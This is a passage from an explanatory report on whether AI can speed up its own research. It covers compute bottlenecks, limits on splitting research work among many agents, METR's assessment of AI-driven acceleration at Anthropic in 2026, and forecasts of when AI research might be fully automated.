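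The data do not show which version is right, mainly because the companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is most serious for the version with frontier-sized experiments, because it assumes that the number of experiments each company can run is constant, so the estimate of σ can reflect only changes in headcount. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

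The wages are partly guesses from job advertisements, and the headcounts include people who do no research. The companies were also scaling up everything at once, which makes it hard to isolate their response to prices. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Because there are no good figures for AI, sceptics have used figures from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its present speed. Tom Davidson responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

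Some of Davidson's points are about the borrowed figures. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. That takes human firms years, but he thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

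Davidson's more important argument is that the scarce input is experiments, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow, and a low σ does much less harm. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better software does not increase their number because companies use the gains to train more capable models. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. That history is also hard to reconcile with a σ of zero.

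Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee. Their median guess was six times faster, already above the table's ceiling of 5.7 for a σ of 0.71. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

He concludes that σ for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. As the table shows, a hundred times as much thinking would raise output 6-fold at the low end of that range and 10-fold at the high end, while a million times as much would raise it 24-fold and 1,000-fold. Compute would therefore hold back the late stages of an explosion much more than the early ones. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software efficiency could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Epoch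 AI published a more sceptical view in a 2026 newsletter. Its author expects compute to be a strong bottleneck but still puts the chance of a similar leap at about 15 per cent, which is within Davidson's range.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Developers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the finished model, and some of the best ideas show their full benefit only in very large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. At 10^15 calculations of training, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to do equally well. At 3 × 10^16 calculations, it needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to 10^23, it would need more than 20,000 times as much.

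Most of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, and the benefits of both grow with scale. So the rapid software progress researchers saw may have come from a few old ideas that worked better as companies bought more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out, and estimates of r that rest on it would prove too high.

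However, this is a large extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 calculations, five powers of ten short of the scale in question. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Its analysis suggests that software efficiency has been rising about tenfold a year, well above the threefold rate behind some estimates of r. This correction would make r several times higher, while the other would lower it. On balance, the analysis lowers the estimated likelihood of an explosion but does not rule one out.

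### Work that will not divide

Even with unlimited chips, researchers working in parallel would duplicate some of one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models underestimate this duplication. Their exponent λ accounts for some of it, but they still assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Under that assumption, enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

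Trammell adds that the effect of automation is limited by the pace of improvement in the tools for splitting up work, coordinating it and combining the results. If the tools keep up with the number of researchers, the standard analysis holds. If they lag behind the researchers but improve faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

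AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know instead of training for years. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off jump. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Training time sets another limit, because many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but beyond some point they do not make a single run finish sooner. Suppose a company spends one month planning a model and three months training it. If AI reduced the planning time to zero, the cycle would still take three months, and the company would produce models only a third faster. Shorter runs would ease this limit only up to a point. Trammell still expects automated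 research to bring a technological explosion, and says nobody has measured these limits.

### Data and research judgement

Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the possible bottlenecks. But they also cite work finding that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of each piece of data, which would ease the shortage. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most recent software progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples written by other models, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. If AI can write good exercises for the next model and grade the answers, data could speed up self-improvement.

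In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. But the teacher has to be trained first, so distillation is better for reducing the compute that existing abilities require than for creating new ones.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that work on data would resist automation. It relies on exploration, intuition and committing large training runs to hunches, while AI systems do best when they can optimise a clear score. For example, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning, a result that no score would have led them to. Lambert also cited models' failure to make discoveries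 despite all they had memorised as a reason for caution. That argument is weaker now that AI has solved a famous mathematical problem. The argument about judgement has held up better, because a mathematician can check a proof, while a hunch about data can be tested only with an expensive training run.

Lambert was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI makes AI research up to 100 times as fast within a few years. A defender of the forecast replied in the comments that it already treats messy research as hard. The forecast assumes that AI able to do all the programming would speed up research only about fivefold, and that people working without AI help would then need roughly five years to build AI that beats humans at the whole job of research. The disagreement is about how long those remaining abilities would take to develop.

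### The tasks left to people

A single unautomated task need not stop the self-improvement loop, because people can move to it from other tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many complementary tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and AI can do half of them in unlimited quantity, research output can rise to at most four times what people would achieve alone. Moving everyone to the other half doubles the work done there, and the abundance of the automated half doubles output again. The limit rises to 100 times the human level if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and to 10,000 times at 99 per cent. A σ below 1 therefore need not stop the loop if the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking fast enough.

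Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks. If it has 100 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 900, its output can never exceed that of 1,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. With a workforce of fixed size, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

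Tadepalli calculates a return to research effort for each kind of progress, efficiency and capability, and each return must exceed 1. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, which gives a return of 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent.

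Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, although a company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. It also assumes that AI automates tasks in order from shortest to longest. If the last task to be automated is instead judging which direction to pursue, which might take an expert only an afternoon, the capability figure could be much too high.

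Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way progress could stall. If training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where results are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and less with new model designs.

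### How to measure the limits

Two of that paper's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test of how well thinking can replace compute. A company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the company could use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest version is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

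The CES formula suggests that we would learn little from the survey. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, by 41 per cent if it is 1 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. Multiplying labour by a hundred, which one company can do only with AI, gives 2, 10 and 30 times the output for the same three values, and even a rough experiment could tell these apart.

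Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. If adding agents brought diminishing returns, researchers could vary the compute to find out why. If more chips restored the lost progress, the agents had lacked the compute to run enough experiments. If not, they had probably been duplicating one another's work or waiting for one another's results. To learn whether the need for experiments grows with the size of the largest models, researchers would have to repeat the test at several scales, and only a few companies have enough chips to run it at the largest.

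## What AI already contributes to AI research

Without experiments like these, the evidence has to come from watching research as it happens, mostly inside the companies that sell the models. Such evidence could support three different conclusions. AI may help a researcher finish a given task sooner. It may speed up a whole company or field, which is harder because a researcher who writes code in half the time may still wait just as long for a training run. Or AI may contribute so much to its own improvement that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI helped with tasks, and fairly good evidence that one company, Anthropic, had sped up. Whether progress could keep speeding up without more staff and chips was still an open question.

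### Help with particular tasks

The best-designed study of how much AI helps programmers is now out of date. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the study, for which METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects in the spring of 2025. The developers picked 246 tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

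METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools. The raw results show some sign of a speed-up, but METR (2026) calls them very weak evidence of how large it is. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. After talking to participants, METR thinks AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

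AI companies have handed over more and more of their own work to AI. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey by Anthropic of 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones, to its model Claude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a larger goal, which is to build an automated AI researcher.

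According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, people still supply the goal in engineering but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. After 800 hours of work costing $18,000, they scored 97 per cent on a measure where human researchers had reached 23 per cent. The result is impressive, but the problem came with a way to score answers, and people had already decided it was worth solving.

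Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output will have grown by less. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output. As a rough illustration, if coding makes up 40 per cent of research and nothing else changes, the formula for σ = 1 implies that eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

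Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If an agent writes ten lines where a person would have written two, the line count rises without more research getting done. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model give a much higher figure, estimating that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimates come from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR finds such reports hard to interpret, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and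 framing. That survey covered 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The 2025 trial is another reason for caution, although it would be much harder to imagine a twelvefold gain by mistake than a 20 per cent one.

### A faster company

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether all this help speeds up progress. Anthropic gave them scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing power, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results.

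The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and takes longer to reach a ceiling than a single test. Anthropic calculates it from both internal and public tests. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The size of the speed-up depends a good deal on the method:

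| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, with the change placed in October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Lorica (2026) points out the two middle rows in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considers METR's central finding significant. The lower figure with other companies' models suggests Anthropic may partly have been catching up. METR says it could be overstating the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

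Such estimates can be fragile, as an earlier case shows. In April 2026 Anthropic released scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which had gained about 8 points on Anthropic's index in two months, compared with about six months for a gain of that size before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's two estimates of the change in trend, which differ by when the faster trend began. If it began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

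Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, listed explanations for the jump other than AI doing research. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up or using an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring progress forward once but could not go on at the same rate. Anthropic credited the jump to human work, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

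By the autumn, METR had better evidence from three more models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones do not. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute, one of Todd's explanations, did not cause the acceleration.

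Sceptics can still argue that Anthropic's growing spending on chips gave it more compute for experiments or for running AI agents. More compute for agents hardly counts against METR's conclusion, since the feedback is supposed to work by running more AI researchers. More compute for experiments would be a real alternative explanation, because it would have sped up human researchers too.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

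The index also measures the kind of work that AI does best. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to messier work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* fits eight kinds of trend line to the data and dates an industry-wide acceleration to 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But it finds that progress on tasks that are hard to verify may not have sped up. A new training method can therefore change the pace of progress, and an index of checkable tasks may exaggerate how general the change is. However, METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

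### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much.

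Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress attracts investors. But it also had a reason to report a smaller speed-up, because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Its private report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The report's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

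METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These arrangements make METR's judgement more credible than Anthropic's own, but they cannot replace the missing data.

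### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If compute keeps its old pace and the total doubles, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, since a half from compute and one and a half from algorithms make two. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.
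2. Researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. With labour and experimental compute equally important, and σ equal to 1, research output is √(K × L). Doubling or tripling output with no extra experiments then takes four or nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping to the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

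She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each of them a team of ten would achieve much less.

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate matches the twelvefold gain that staff report surprisingly well. The match lends her estimate some support because the two figures come from different sources, but hers is very sensitive to its assumptions, and she says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible. Her calculation assumes that σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights, and experimental compute did not also grow faster, even unlimited thinking could only double research output, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would be impossible. If METR's estimate is right, then either thinking replaces experiments fairly easily, or Anthropic also had many more experiments to work with, or better algorithms reduced the compute each experiment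 needed. The public data do not show which of these happened, although the answer matters for how much further the acceleration could go.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Well before these figures appeared, people disagreed about what AI's growing role in research meant. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers saw signs that fully automated research was coming, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools. A doubled pace would be a lot to expect from a mundane tool, but METR learned from Anthropic that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish likewise says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

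Cotra's third step gives some reason to think the feedback is already working. If the easy ideas are running out faster and Anthropic is hiring at about the old rate, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. The staff's estimates did double within a few months, though they are weak evidence. METR also found no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop progress within the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

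None of this meets the test for a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic was still adding both researchers and chips. Two months before METR published its findings, Naam had estimated that the loop was roughly five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. A doubled pace at one company might shrink that gap, but redoing his calculation would require detailed figures on Anthropic's staff and compute, which are not public.

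One year of scores is also too little to show the shape of the curve. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 15.5 points a year. It would have gained 29 points over the past year if the pace had jumped to 29 points a year last October and stayed there, or if the pace had climbed steadily from 15.5 to 42.5. A single improvement in tools could cause the jump, while a strengthening feedback loop would cause the steady climb. The two are hard to tell apart with only a handful of models to plot. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration because some of Anthropic's growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

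## When AI might be able to do all research

To estimate when AI could fully automate research, some forecasters extend a trend in what AI models can do, some simulate how AI would speed up AI research, and some ask experts. Their answers run from early 2027 to the next century, partly because they are dating different events, such as the automation of AI research, of all desk work or of all work. They also disagree about how much self-improvement will speed up progress before then.

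### Extending the trend in time horizons

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and times them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

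Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent models have doubled it about every 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, 14 times as long, so it is 3.8 doublings away. At the faster pace those take about 13 months. The same sum gives dates for longer tasks:

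| Task length, at 50 per cent success | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One year | April 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten years | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, which alone could put the March 2027 date anywhere from July 2026 to July 2027. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limits. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

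Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend, which they put at one doubling every three months, and find that AI would complete projects of several months by mid-2028. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach that length in 2027 at the same pace. Their date fits better with a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Doubling every three months would bring that to seven or eight months of work by mid-2028.

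A month on METR's scale may be much less than a month of real research. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people METR times are new to the problem, so someone who knew the project would often be faster. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR drew its human sample from a small, biased group of peers. Horizons also vary greatly by type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, compared with the factor of about four its author had expected.

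AI's time horizons are shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If AI improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would delay the forecast milestones by about 18 months, but Naam finds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than forecast. Redwood Research estimates a smaller gap, with horizons on randomly chosen company tasks a half or a third as long as METR's, and does not see it widening rapidly.

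Naam is right that ordinary company work is the better guide to automating a whole job, but it is a poorer guide to when AI starts to speed up research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that companies would double the pace of their research once models could handle six-month tasks. METR found roughly that pace at Anthropic in autumn 2026, when the best available models could handle tasks of only 30 to 40 hours, by one benchmark-based estimate.

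### Models of automated research

A forecaster can model the research process, including the help that AI gives, instead of extending one trend. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The prediction was less firm than the title suggests. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to program without human help, but Kokotajlo has since said that their forecasts at publication were for later than 2027, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Both can be true, because the chance of much later dates moves the median past the most likely year.

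The group now dates three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

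Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider time horizons a weak guide to when the Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows what horizon it requires or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was instead 1.2, the upper figure in METR's follow-up study of programmers, the same calculation gives a date a year later.

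The full model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Its three authors still had different median dates for the Automated Coder, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved it to mid-2028.

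Forecasts changed again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Running the full model and keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 gives February 2027, or a later date if they must also match a lower estimate for May 2026.

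So a date of 2027 depends heavily on about a year of evidence from one company, not on a strong feedback loop. Most of the methods share that evidence, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. Three months earlier, even the fastest version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of this size by November at less than 4 per cent. The authors have not settled why it was wrong. They have good reason to move their dates, but a model that was so wrong over three months can't support very precise forecasts for the next twelve.

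### Asking experts

Surveys don't require a model, but their results depend on how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives results from the latest large survey of AI researchers, from autumn 2023. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116, down from 2164. The two dates are 69 years apart, although the questions describe nearly the same event.

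In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

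Few forecasters expected a strong feedback loop when researchers asked them directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The estimate rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, who agreed that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it might happen.

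### Why the dates differ

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. The table includes these with the other forecasts.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are better than the best people without AI | Likely in 2027 |
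| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark | Automated AI research | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work | Median of 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median of 2050 |
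| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Median of 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median of 2116 |

The four earliest dates are all for AI research, and the later ones are for much broader milestones. AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that build the models, so AI could plausibly do it long before it could do every office job. OpenAI's date and the panel's could therefore both be right.

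Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to be at least as capable as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028. The panel adds conditions about cost, commercial release and agreement among its members, but these can hardly explain a gap of two decades. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI research is automated. If r is well above 1 and experiments don't hold progress back, automated researchers could soon produce AI that does other desk work. If not, companies may have to automate each occupation slowly, using data and feedback from that occupation. The panel also answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic, so its next forecasts may give earlier dates.

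### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

Short-range forecasts have also underestimated progress. In the 2026 survey, experts expected the longest horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In January, Cotra guessed that the 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours by December, but by March considered this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR projected in 2025 that models would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia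 artificial* (2025). On the newer trend, they would do so in 2027.

Long-range models have been wrong about particular inputs. According to a comment in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, older forecasts by Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the actual figure was about 200 per cent.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Second Thoughts objected that measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised an earlier version of that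 grade, while the speed-up in research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. By November the AI Futures Project estimated that the AI-driven speed-up, the quantity that matters most to the forecast, was five months ahead of the scenario, having put it far behind only months before. This surprised some insiders as well as sceptics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

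This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give a late date for any milestone a benchmark can measure. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do every job, because nobody has yet been able to check such a forecast.

### What each link needs from the date

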